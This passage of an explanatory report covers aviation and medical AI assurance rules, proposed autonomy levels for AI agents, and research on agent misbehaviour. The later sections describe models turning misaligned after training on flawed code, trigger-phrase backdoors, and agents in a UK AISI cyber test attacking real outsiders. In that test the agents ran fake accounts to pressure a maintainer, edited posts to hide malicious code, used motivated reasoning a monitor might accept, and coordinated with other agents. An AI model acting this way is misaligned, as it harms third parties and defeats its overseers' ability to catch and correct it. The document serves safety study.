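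EASA concedes that such limits are often too loose to be useful for neural networks, and suggests using a large test set instead. With about 18,500 independent test images, a standard statistical inequality puts the error rate in use within 1 percentage point of the test error rate, with 95 percent confidence.

But neither calculation covers distribution shift, because both assume that the images in use come from the same distribution as the sample. The guarantee therefore depends on the quality of the ODD and of the evidence that the images represent it. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, finds that EASA's guidance gives developers little help in turning assumptions about how an aircraft will operate into an ODD and then into a network.

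### The proposals of 2025 and 2026

EASA's guidance is not yet binding. In November 2025, the agency proposed its first detailed specifications for AI in aviation, partly to meet the requirements of the EU AI Act. They cover systems that assist people or work alongside them. Comments closed in March 2026, and by September EASA had not published its replies, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal would apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation.

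In June 2026, EASA (2026) also released a draft third edition of its guidance, Proposed Issue 03, for comment until August 12. The draft adds Level 3, where people may supervise from a distance or not at all. It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to symbolic AI, which draws conclusions from a store of explicit knowledge.

Because EASA includes symbolic AI, its boundary does not simply separate written from learned behavior. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the draft's opening chapters, explains that people write the knowledge but a reasoning engine draws inferences from it, so nobody has specified every result. This boundary is sensible if the aim is to give extra scrutiny to systems whose behavior is hard to establish in advance.

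Another, riskier change in the draft would let EASA lower the required assurance level by one step if a company shows that its AI makes operations safer overall. A system can be safer on average and still fail in rare scenes, as Waymo's taxis did. EASA would limit this risk by excluding the most catastrophic kinds of failure from the reduction and setting a minimum assurance level.

### Learned and learning systems

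The FAA distinguishes *learned* systems, which developers train and then install in a fixed version, from *learning* systems, which keep changing while people use them.

The runway detector is a learned system. Its maker could train a better version on images from customers' flights, but each new version would have to pass safety assurance before release. If the detector instead adjusted its own weights after every landing, two aircraft delivered on the same day could have different, untested networks a week later. The FAA considers it impossible to approve each version of such a system, so the evidence would have to cover the learning process itself. The FAA regards this as a research problem that may require new regulations, such as repeated certification. EASA goes further in Issue 02 and refuses applications for systems that learn in service.

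The distinction is useful because a test result applies to a learned system until someone installs a new version, but may be out of date for a learning system after the next flight. Freezing a network doesn't improve how it generalizes, however, and the world around it keeps changing. If airports replace their runway lights with a new kind, a frozen detector may get worse. The FAA expects developers to consider the conditions a system will meet over its whole life, and to deal with later changes through the aircraft's continuing safety program.

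The FAA also separates learning from the division of work between pilots and automation. It wants regulators to treat problems between the two as human factors problems, unless AI adds a risk that other automation lacks. It refuses to call AI a copilot, partly because pilots might then expect AI to fail the way a person does. EASA, by contrast, uses a "virtual co-pilot" as its example of Level 2B. The FAA's caution seems justified for learned systems, because one that can land in sunshine could still mistake a canal for a runway, which a human copilot with the same ability would not usually do.

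### Medical updates approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates manufacturers that may want to retrain a diagnostic network every few months. In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA distinguished "locked" algorithms, which give the same result each time they receive the same input and do not change with use, from adaptive algorithms, which do change. The AI devices it had authorized by then typically had locked algorithms.

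Locking makes a device easier to evaluate but also preserves its mistakes. A manufacturer that wanted to correct them might have to submit a new application for each important change. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA approve future changes as part of the first application, as Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024) explains. The agency issued final guidance in December 2024 and the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025.

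Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, describes what a plan should contain: the changes the manufacturer intends to make, the methods it will use to develop, validate and introduce them, and an assessment of their impact. Suppose a device looks for bleeding in brain scans, and its manufacturer wants to retrain it for a new make of scanner. The plan might contain:

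- *The change.* The manufacturer will add images from the new scanner to the training data. The device will still look only for bleeding.
- *The method.* The manufacturer will test the retrained network on 2,000 scans that it has never used in development. It will release the update only if the network finds at least 92 percent of bleeds on both makes of scanner, and it will tell hospitals what has changed.
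- *The impact.* The manufacturer will weigh the benefit for hospitals with the new scanner against the risk that the network gets worse elsewhere, for example on scans of children.

If the network passes, the manufacturer can release it without a new application. If it finds only 90 percent of bleeds, the old version stays in use. The plan would not cover teaching the device to detect skull fractures as well, because that would be a new use.

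With such a plan, the FDA doesn't have to decide after the fact whether retraining counts as an important change. The Pentagon's directive leaves that question open for weapons.

A plan can still fail if the manufacturer keeps reusing the same test. Suppose a network that is slightly too weak has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck. If the manufacturer independently tests 20 such networks, the chance that at least one passes is about 64 percent. EASA similarly warns that a developer who reworks a network after seeing its test results may need a new test set.

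### What a general-purpose agent breaks

These schemes depend on a stated use, a describable range of inputs and control of the training data. An AI agent for open-ended work may have none of these. The lack of a stated use matters most because the other two depend on it.

EASA suggests that authorities ask, among other questions, "What should the system not be used for?" The maker of the runway detector can answer that it should not be used to detect roads or helicopter pads. The developer of a general-purpose agent can forbid certain tasks, but the product is meant to do tasks the developer has not listed. A user may ask it to plan a trip and then repair a database. Without a stated use, no one can decide which inputs belong in the ODD or whether the training data represent them well.

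There are more possible runway images, and more possible inputs to an agent, than anyone could check. But distance, visibility, sun angle and a few other properties describe much of what matters about a runway image, so engineers can group images by these properties and look for combinations with no images. The agent is different because nobody has a similar short list for everything it might read in emails, web pages and computer files.

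Companies that build agents on another firm's model usually have little control over the training data. They cannot trace each document to its source and may not know whether the data included their test questions. The model's developer knows much more about the data but still cannot show that they represent a use customers have not yet chosen.

The FAA's distinction between learned and learning systems is also less clear for agents, many of which can save notes about earlier tasks and read them later. The model's weights never change, so it is a learned system. But a saved note may change how the agent acts, and a test run before the note was written would not show this. For safety purposes, an agent with a lasting memory is closer to a learning system, and testers would have to examine what it can save and how this affects its actions.

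Several of the duties could still apply to agents. A developer can freeze each version of a model, test it before release and set the passing score in advance, as in a change control plan. It can also record what agents do and look for unfamiliar kinds of tasks. The proposed third edition of EASA's guidance also allows an independent system to take over some supervision when no person is watching. None of this requires a complete list of uses, although the tests will cover only the tasks someone thought to include.

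EASA has begun to extend its scheme to language models. According to mefby, the draft allows companies to use ready-made models if they evaluate performance carefully and a failure would have limited consequences. For instance, an airline might use a language model to summarize maintenance reports for an engineer who also reads the originals, since the task is narrow enough to test and the reports are similar enough to describe. The agency still does not think it can certify artificial general intelligence.

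This approach works by removing most of the model's generality. The evidence would cover only summaries of maintenance reports, so if the airline wanted the same model to order spare parts, it would have to define the new use, run new tests and estimate the harm again. Repeating this work may be reasonable in aviation, where companies already expect to certify each function. The approach is much less useful to the developer of an agent whose users change its job every day.

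## Levels of autonomy proposed for AI agents

Users often give AI agents new jobs, so most classifications of agents describe how an agent and its user share the work, whatever the work is. According to *Defining AI Agents*, some scales rate the agent's performance on tasks, others its role, and others the user's role. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) proposed an influential early scale in *Levels of AGI*. They wanted to describe progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI) in steps, as the car industry's levels had done for driving.

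### Capability levels that unlock autonomy levels

Morris and colleagues first rated systems by performance and generality. A "competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile and an "exceptional" one the 99th. A narrow system does a clearly defined set of tasks, while a general one does a wide range of tasks and can learn new skills. In 2023, they rated ChatGPT as "emerging AGI", the lowest level of general AI.

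"Levels of AGI" proposes six levels of autonomy and predicts how capable an AI would have to be before people were likely to use it at each level.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example from 2023 | Capability probably needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Sketching with a pencil | None |
| 1 | Tool | Checking grammar | Competent narrow AI |
| 2 | Consultant | Summarizing documents on request | Expert narrow AI or emerging AGI |
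| 3 | Collaborator | Training a chess player | Expert narrow AI or competent AGI |
| 4 | Expert | Leading a scientific project with human feedback | Expert AGI |
| 5 | Agent | Acting as an autonomous personal assistant | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence |

"Levels of AGI" argues that capability "unlocks" a level of autonomy but does not determine which level people choose. For example, a driving instructor may want a car with no automation even when fully self-driving cars are common.

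The prediction for Level 5 now looks wrong, partly because people began using agents without supervision long before the agents were exceptional at most tasks. But Morris and colleagues set a demanding standard for Level 5, at which a fully autonomous AI acts as people want without constant oversight and consults them when it should. Their definition therefore includes good behavior, which later scales dropped.

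Morris and colleagues deliberately rate what a system can do and ignore how it does it, so an agent's rating on either of their scales would not depend on whether it followed written rules. They put Deep Blue, a chess computer that relied largely on hand-written knowledge of the game, in the same class as AlphaGo, which learned to play Go.

Their generality rating comes closer to measuring generalization, because a system has to do well on many kinds of tasks and testers would keep adding new ones. But they assume that once a system passes most of a broad test, any remaining failures will eventually be "so specialized or atypical as to be practically irrelevant". That is doubtful, because a situation that makes up 0.1 percent of use can still cause most of a system's failures.

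### Five roles for the user

Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang of the University of Washington separated autonomy from capability in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They argue that a developer can choose how much the user takes part even when the model, tools and environment are fixed. In their example, an agent on an ordinary computer can browse the web, run code and write documents, and its user wants to understand how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

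| Level | User's role | How the research report gets written |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and leads the research. The agent suggests search terms, summarizes reports on request and completes lines of code. |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it. They divide the tasks, and the user can take over the agent's share at any time. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent does most of the work and asks which topics to explore further. The user can request changes but cannot take control. |
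| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it needs a password or a decision, such as confirmation of the report's format. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report. The user can read its activity log and switch it off, but cannot redirect it. |

Levels 3 and 4 differ in the questions the agent asks. At Level 3, it might ask what the user wants from the report, while at Level 4 it proposes a bulleted document and asks for a yes or no. The role names describe the user, so "consultant" here means a person who advises the agent, whereas Morris and colleagues use it for an AI that advises a person.

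Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to act on an intention. Giving a system more tools increases its agency. An agent that has many tools but keeps asking for advice has more agency and less autonomy than a program that runs all day unsupervised but can use only a calculator.

In this framework, the user can be another AI agent. If a chatbot sends a medical question to a specialist agent, the chatbot is the specialist's user. The approver at Level 4 can therefore be another agent, with no person involved, so a regulator who wanted human approval would have to require it separately.

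The five roles would apply unchanged to a rule-based agent. A script that downloads ten government tables, pauses for a password and prints a report would be at Level 4, like the learned agent in the example. If one of the tables has moved, the script stops with an error message, whereas the learned agent looks for a replacement and may choose a table that measures something else.

### Autonomy certificates

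Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The body would run its own private tests before issuing a certificate that other developers and other agents could read. A Level 3 certificate might support an argument that an agent is safe for some high-stakes job because it consults a person before acting.

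Each certificate would cover one combination of model, prompts, tools and environment. A developer who changed any of these would have to renew it, though minor updates might go through faster. This is an advantage over the car industry's levels, which can stay the same after retraining. The renewal requirement also shows the limits of treating autonomy as a separate choice, because Feng and colleagues accept that a new tool or environment can change how an agent interacts with its user, even if the developer meant the user's role to stay the same.

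The proposed test ties autonomy levels even more closely to capability. Evaluators first let the agent work alone, and if it reaches a pass mark, they rate it Level 5. If it doesn't, they add approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration until it passes.

Suppose the pass mark is 80 percent, and an agent completes 70 percent of the tasks alone and 85 percent with approvals, which puts it at Level 4. If the developer then installs a better model that completes 82 percent alone, the agent moves to Level 5, even though its approval buttons and instructions haven't changed. The test measures how much help an agent needs, but the taxonomy's definition of autonomy concerns how much involvement the developer designed. A certifier would need to know both whether the agent can act alone and whether anything stops it from doing so.

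A rule-based agent would receive the same certificate, but the evidence for that certificate could be much stronger. If ordinary code requires confirmation before every payment, an inspector can read that code, even if a learned model chooses the payments. If the model decides when to ask for confirmation, the inspector has only test results, and the agent might fail to ask in a situation the tests left out.

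### Permitted and effective autonomy

The claim that autonomy is a design choice is true of *permitted autonomy*, which is what a developer or user authorizes an agent to do without asking. For example, a company can require confirmation for every payment, however capable the model becomes. *Effective autonomy* is what the agent actually does without human involvement, and it also depends on the agent's abilities, its access and how closely people monitor it. All three can change while the label for the user's role stays the same.

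A Level 4 agent contacts its user only when it gets stuck or needs approval, so a more capable agent, which gets stuck less often, makes less contact. An agent that gets stuck on 5 percent of steps will contact the user about five times in a 100-step task that needs no approvals. If a better model gets stuck on 0.2 percent of steps, and the steps are independent, about 82 percent of such tasks will finish with no contact, though the user is still officially an approver.

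AI agents can also complete longer tasks than before. The AI evaluation organization METR has found that the 50 percent time horizon, the length of task in human working time that a model completes half the time, doubles every few months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks. A user who checks only finished work can therefore have far more of it to review.

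People do not necessarily give agents as much freedom as the agents can handle. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic study republished by The Greek Courier, found that only about one in 1,000 turns in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, ran for more than 42 minutes before stopping. METR estimated that a model at the time could complete tasks that would take a person nearly 5 hours, in tests with no human interaction and no real consequences. Anthropic warned against comparing the two figures directly. An agent might do several hours' worth of human work in 42 minutes.

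CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that the longest runs nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. They grew smoothly across model releases, which Anthropic took as a sign that better models were not the only cause. This partly supports Feng and colleagues, because capability alone did not set the level of autonomy. But users' habits also changed, which suggests that a developer's design does not set it alone either.

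Experienced users more often let Claude Code act without approving each step, but they interrupted it more often too. They do not fit neatly into either of the top two roles, approver and observer, because an approver mostly waits for the agent to ask and an observer cannot redirect it. The interruptions are mildly reassuring evidence that these users were still paying attention, but they don't show what share of the agent's mistakes the users caught.

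Users who approve each step may stop reading what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests in a week, four of them harmful, and a user who reads a harmful request refuses it 90 percent of the time. If the user reads every request, an average of 0.4 harmful actions get through. If the user reads one in ten and approves the rest, about 3.6 get through, roughly nine times as many, even though the agent's level of autonomy is the same. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that if a Level 4 agent needs only a simple approval to earn money by itself, its risks are similar to those of a Level 5 agent.

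Wider access can increase the harm an agent could do without changing anyone's role. Suppose a user gives a Level 4 agent the password to a customer database so that it can draw a chart. The agent is still supposed to ask before taking consequential actions, but if it misjudges which actions are consequential, it can now delete the records. Feng and colleagues treat tools as a matter of agency, so keeping the level the same is consistent with their scheme. A company that chose its safeguards by level alone would miss the change. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* measures autonomy by the five roles, so this limitation already affects a scheme for rating risk.

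### Setting permission below capability

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil, 2026) uses one scale, C1 to C5, for what an agent can do and another, A1 to A5, for what a company lets it do (its Allowed Autonomy Level).

| Level | What the agent can do (C) | What the company allows (A) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognize patterns or return results when called | Perform a single task when a person calls it |
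| 2 | Reason and advise | Make recommendations, while people carry out every action |
| 3 | Plan and use tools for a task that a person defined | Act under supervision, with approval, a way to undo the action or another safeguard |
| 4 | Plan and complete open-ended work from a goal | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, with nobody approving each step |
| 5 | Run and adapt a whole operation | Make decisions under policies that people set beforehand |

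Reviewers first assess the agent's capability, which sets the highest permission it can have. They then consider whether the risk is acceptable and lower the permission until it is. If the risk is too high even at A1, the developers have to redesign the system.

ExxonMobil has used the method on two systems. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. Its component agents are each at C3, but together they can diagnose a gap and start a repair, so reviewers rated the whole system C4. The company runs it at A3, with a person approving consequential actions, because the wrong repair job could corrupt other data. The second system helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is capable of C3 but runs at A2, because a wrong choice of equipment is hard to undo once the equipment is down a well.

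This is a better guide to safeguards than a single number because the company has to consider whether actions can be reversed and whether anyone can check the output. But it still describes the autonomy the company permits, which can differ from the agent's effective autonomy. In the drilling system, hard limits on repeated steps and a permanent record of actions help keep the two close. Without such controls, "A3" would be little more than an instruction. The capability rating also depends on tests, and an agent may be able to do something that nobody tested.

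Zheng and colleagues left technical details out of the levels so the levels would not go out of date. A rule-based agent with the same observable abilities would therefore get the same C rating, though reviewers might accept more risk from it because they could inspect its rules.

The scale suits simple fixed-rule automation less well. A controller that opens a valve whenever the pressure passes 10 bar has almost no ability to reason, so it would be at C1 and could have at most A1, which means acting only when a person calls it. But the controller is useful because it acts when nobody is there. An engineer can justify letting it act alone by checking its one rule, even though it is far less capable than a language model.

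### Scoring autonomy from code

Inspectors can also estimate an agent's autonomy without running it. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, examined orchestration code, the ordinary software that passes messages between a model, its tools and its user. They studied applications built with AutoGen, a free toolkit for making agents, and scored each one as lower, middle or higher on five attributes:

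- *Actions.* The agent can only converse, can use particular tools, or can run any code.
- *Environment.* It runs under tight limits, in a protected container, or with access to both the internet and the computer it runs on.
- *Orchestration.* The developer fixed the sequence of exchanges between agents, left it flexible but finite, or set no end to it.
- *Human involvement.* The agent always consults the user, consults the user about when to stop, or never does.
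- *Observability.* The user gets explanations or a dashboard, only technical logs exist, or there are no logs.

Some evidence of an agent's autonomy is easy to find in its settings. AutoGen's setting for human input has three values: "always", "terminate" and "never". An agent set to "never" will not wait for a person, although another agent in the same application might.

Three researchers scored ten applications. Eight got the highest score for actions, seven for environment and seven for working without consulting the user. The raters' agreement was 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For actions it was only 0.30, partly because developers can add their own tools in ways that are hard to trace. The low agreement on actions is a serious weakness, because the range of possible actions strongly affects how much harm an agent could do.

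Reading an agent's code is inexpensive, and the agent can't do damage during the test. But Cihon and colleagues note that reading code can't reveal behavior that emerges only in use, and Feng and colleagues add that it doesn't show how the agent and user interact. The method is therefore good at finding what the software permits but weaker at measuring effective autonomy.

A fully scripted agent would probably get a lower score for orchestration, since a sequence that developers fixed in advance counts as less autonomous, but its other four scores could stay the same. The method leaves out the model itself, so a developer could replace a well-tested model with an untested one without changing any of the five scores.

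### Using levels to assign liability

In *Levels of Autonomy* (2024), Smakman, Soder and colleagues proposed using levels to help courts decide who should pay when an agent causes harm. Soder, Smakman and colleagues developed the idea in *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), written for interface, a think tank. They borrowed the principle from Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which moves responsibility from the person in the driver's seat to a company when a car drives itself. Their five levels depend on how broad the agent's tasks are, who decides when and how it acts, and how open its environment is.

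Suppose a user tells an agent to order the usual office supplies and it buys 500 chairs instead of five. At Level 1 or 2, the user closely supervised the order and would probably be responsible. At Level 5, the user only set the goal, so more of the liability would fall on the developer. Level 3 is less clear, because the main text of the brief groups it with the levels where users are liable, while in the executive summary responsibility begins to shift to developers at Level 3.

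Most cases would depend on negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm. Soder and colleagues suggest that strict liability, under which a party pays even if it took reasonable care, might suit some Level 5 agents. They expect this to encourage developers to add useful controls, such as approval for financial transactions.

It could also encourage useless approval requests. A developer could add more than anyone could read, and then argue that the user was in control. Canellas and Haga objected to a similar arrangement in Level 2 cars. Soder and colleagues discuss the opposite danger, that users will choose the most autonomous agent available to escape blame. They would therefore leave users with some responsibility for choosing and overseeing agents carefully. Their principle is sound if courts look at how much control a user could realistically exercise,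 but a level based on the number of approval buttons would be poor evidence of that.

A rule-based agent with the same tasks, controls and access would have the same level, although scripts usually have narrower tasks and would tend to rank lower. The two agents would differ more in what their developers could have foreseen. If a script ordered 500 chairs because of a wrong number in a table, anyone who checked the table could have found the mistake, but if a learned agent misunderstood "the usual", the lawyers would have to argue about which tests a reasonable developer would have run. *Position: AI Agents & Liability* (Pan, Swaroop and colleagues) treats adaptability as separate from autonomy when considering which harms are foreseeable, which gives a court a more direct way to account for generalization.

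### The case against fully autonomous agents

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) use a scale of autonomy to argue against building systems at its highest level. The scale ranks systems by how much the learned model determines what the program does. At the lowest level, the program displays the model's output. A "router" chooses between paths that developers wrote, and a "tool call" system chooses a function and its inputs. A "multi-step agent" also decides what to do next and when to stop. A "fully autonomous agent" writes new code and runs it.

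Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Each higher level gives the system more control and people less.
2. The underlying models make mistakes at every level, but with more control, one mistake can lead to others.
3. Up to the fourth level, developers decide which code the agent can use and can block dangerous functions. An agent that writes its own code can do things they did not foresee, and might get around their limits.
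4. Full autonomy has no clear benefit that would justify these risks.

Mitchell and colleagues conclude that developers should build only semi-autonomous agents, over which people keep some control. They reached this view by examining 14 values, including safety, privacy and efficiency, in research, product descriptions and news reports. They found that some benefits also grow with autonomy, such as how much an agent can help its user. Their conclusion is a reasoned forecast, since they did not compare accident rates at different levels of autonomy.

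They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people discovered the error by checking other warning systems. This is a good argument for human checks on irreversible decisions. The warning computers did not run on learned models, so the argument applies to fixed-rule automation as much as to learned agents.

Feng and colleagues agree that the risks of their Level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but they defend some exceptions. A person who cannot follow very complex information might introduce errors that the agent would have avoided. An agent might also work in a closed simulation, where its actions cannot affect anything outside it. These exceptions weaken the claim that full autonomy has no clear benefit, though the first requires evidence that the agent does better alone at the task.

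Another objection is that writing and running code is a poor threshold for full autonomy. Eight of the ten applications that Cihon and colleagues scored could run arbitrary code. People keep a good deal of control over a coding agent that waits for the user's approval before running its program in a sealed container. Mitchell and colleagues partly allow for this by defining full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints". The danger then depends on whether the constraints hold, and the same agent could be acceptable in a sealed container but unacceptable on a hospital's network.

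Of the main proposals, this scale's rating would change most if the agent were rule-based. A script that books flights all night without supervision contains no model that makes decisions, so it would be at the bottom of the scale or off it. Feng and colleagues would put the same script at Level 5 if its user could only watch. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) also has a bottom class for fixed automation, which it describes as reliable on scripted work but unable to cope with minor changes.

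Both scales therefore separate scripts from more flexible systems, but Mitchell and colleagues' levels do not distinguish one learned model from another. If a developer replaces the model in a multi-step agent, the system is still classed as a multi-step agent, even if the new model handles an unfamiliar request quite differently.

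## How agents have behaved outside their training and instructions

If an AI agent's assigned level predicted its behavior, agents at the same level would behave similarly in the same situation, and each would keep to the role its level describes. Experiments and incidents since 2025 provide evidence on both points. When an agent caused or attempted harm, the cause could be how the learned system generalized, access the agent did not need, or poor instructions. Assigning a different level would help with only some of these causes.

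### Training on flawed code

Training a model on a narrow task can change its behavior broadly. Jan Betley and colleagues named this effect *emergent misalignment* in 2025. As *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes, they took safety-trained models and trained them further on examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws. The models learned to write insecure code, but also began to give toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions.

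Betley and colleagues trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant slipped security flaws into code without the user asking for them. It gave misaligned answers to eight selected questions about 20 percent of the time, while the original model never did. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes. Flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause the misaligned answers, and it apparently mattered that the user had not asked for the flaws.

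In another version, the code in the training data contained flaws only when the request included a trigger phrase. The resulting model misbehaved only when given the phrase, so a tester who did not know it might have found nothing wrong.

Later work offers overlapping explanations. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* interprets the effect as erosion of the model's earlier safety training. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) linked a "toxic persona" to a pattern of activity inside the network that grew stronger after the narrow training. They largely restored good behavior with further training on only a few hundred harmless examples. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found that broad misalignment can also come from a more ordinary source, learning to cheat on programming tasks during training. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting greatly reduced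 the spread of misalignment to other behavior, which fits the result for code requested for teaching.

These models mostly answered questions, and their level of autonomy was equally low before and after the extra training. Generalization clearly caused the change in their behavior, and lowering the level further would not have prevented it. A person who reads every answer can reject a toxic one, but may well miss a security flaw in 200 lines of code. The experiments do not show how often such a change happens by accident, because the researchers chose the bad examples deliberately and the effect was strongest in only two of the models they trained.

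### The July 2026 cybersecurity test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, recorded much more serious behavior in agents that could act. In July 2026, it ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. Each agent had to work alone through many steps to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. In 10 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent went beyond the exercise and targeted real people and organizations on the internet. The report counts 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 did this in nine of its 43 runs (about 21 percent).

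In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

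AISI had not assigned the agents a level, but they fit the top one, in which the user only observes. Nobody approved individual steps, and AISI had no live monitoring designed for the exercise. Its security team discovered the problem when it noticed unusual data leaving the system. A reader could have correctly inferred from the level that no one was likely to catch an error in time, but not that the error might be an attempt to deceive a stranger.

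The test conditions limit what the results show about ordinary use. AISI had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a badly configured prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the exercise within its scope. But the same behavior occurred in runs where the agent had the instructions it needed, so the faulty prompt does not fully explain it.

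In four other incidents, Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems after being told they were in a simulation with no internet access. A configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found the first three by searching about 141,000 test transcripts in which it thought Claude might have had internet access. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no further cases as severe. Such incidents were therefore rare in Anthropic's records, although they were common for Mythos 5 in AISI's exercise. The two rates are not directly comparable, because most of Anthropic's transcripts did not combine a hard hacking task with a working internet connection.

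### Replaying the attack

AISI then tested whether better information would have stopped Mythos 5. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. A model can read only so much text at once, so during a long task an agent's software periodically replaces the record of earlier work with a summary. AISI took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code, edited it, and let the model continue. A simulator responded to the model's actions, so nothing reached the internet.

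The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information, each stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise or that the internet was real. The additions did not lower the attack rate. With all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in 25 of 25 replays, either preparing another harmful step or carrying one out. Its true rate in this scenario was therefore at least 89 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

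An explicit ban worked much better. When the researchers also added a section telling the model not to attack, it continued in only three of 25 replays. Poor instructions were therefore a large part of the problem, and AISI could easily have given better ones. But three in 25 is still far too many for an action nobody should take. The ban might have worked better in the original instructions, where developers normally put such limits, than in a summary of earlier work.

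After about four additions to the summary, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise, but it still attacked when it resumed the task. Six of the seven models compared showed this gap between answers and actions. The result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models.

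Asking an agent what it would do may be an unreliable way to decide how much autonomy to give it. AISI (2026) describes alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including keeping to the limits people set. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's alignment training carried over well to direct questions but less well to long, difficult tasks. That would be a failure of generalization, but the evidence is indirect because AISI did not have detailed information about the training.

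Mythos 5 often justified its attack by claiming that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid reason for this belief. The most common was that the project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. All the invalid reasons they found supported the conclusion that let the model continue. They call this "motivated reasoning", probably aimed at finishing the task. Such reasoning makes supervision harder, because a monitor that reads it may accept the excuse. Anthropic found that its monitor would probably have missed one of the company's incidents for this reason.

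### Eight models in the same role

The researchers tested eight models in 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios to see whether the behavior was limited to one run. Each agent had a permitted target and worked without a person approving its steps. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason it gave in its written reasoning when it did not.

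| Model | Developer | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
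| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Eight models given the same role misbehaved at rates ranging from zero to 60 percent. This is the most direct evidence that an autonomy level does not predict how often agents misbehave. The two models with a rate of zero may have held back for different reasons. GPT-5.5 did so mostly because an attack looked impractical, so it might attack where attacking was easier.

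Anthropic's later models behaved much better than Mythos 5, but it is unclear whether this was because their training had improved or because they recognized that they were being tested. They were much more likely to suspect a test of alignment, a possibility Mythos 5 considered in only 2 percent of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right.

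AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that OpenAI's models changed in the opposite direction, with Astra attacking more often than its two predecessors. But in 89 percent of runs, Astra's reasoning included the correct statement that the results of its actions were fabricated, so it might behave differently on the real internet. Opus 4.8's attack rate may be too low, because it ran out of room for text before the planned end of 153 of its 200 runs. All the scenarios involved hacking exercises with the developers' filters off, so the percentages are not estimates for office work.

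### Cheating that spreads between agents

During AISI's exercise, one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had created. Later agents found and used these. AISI ran each agent as a separate test, so a description of one agent's role would not have covered this cooperation.

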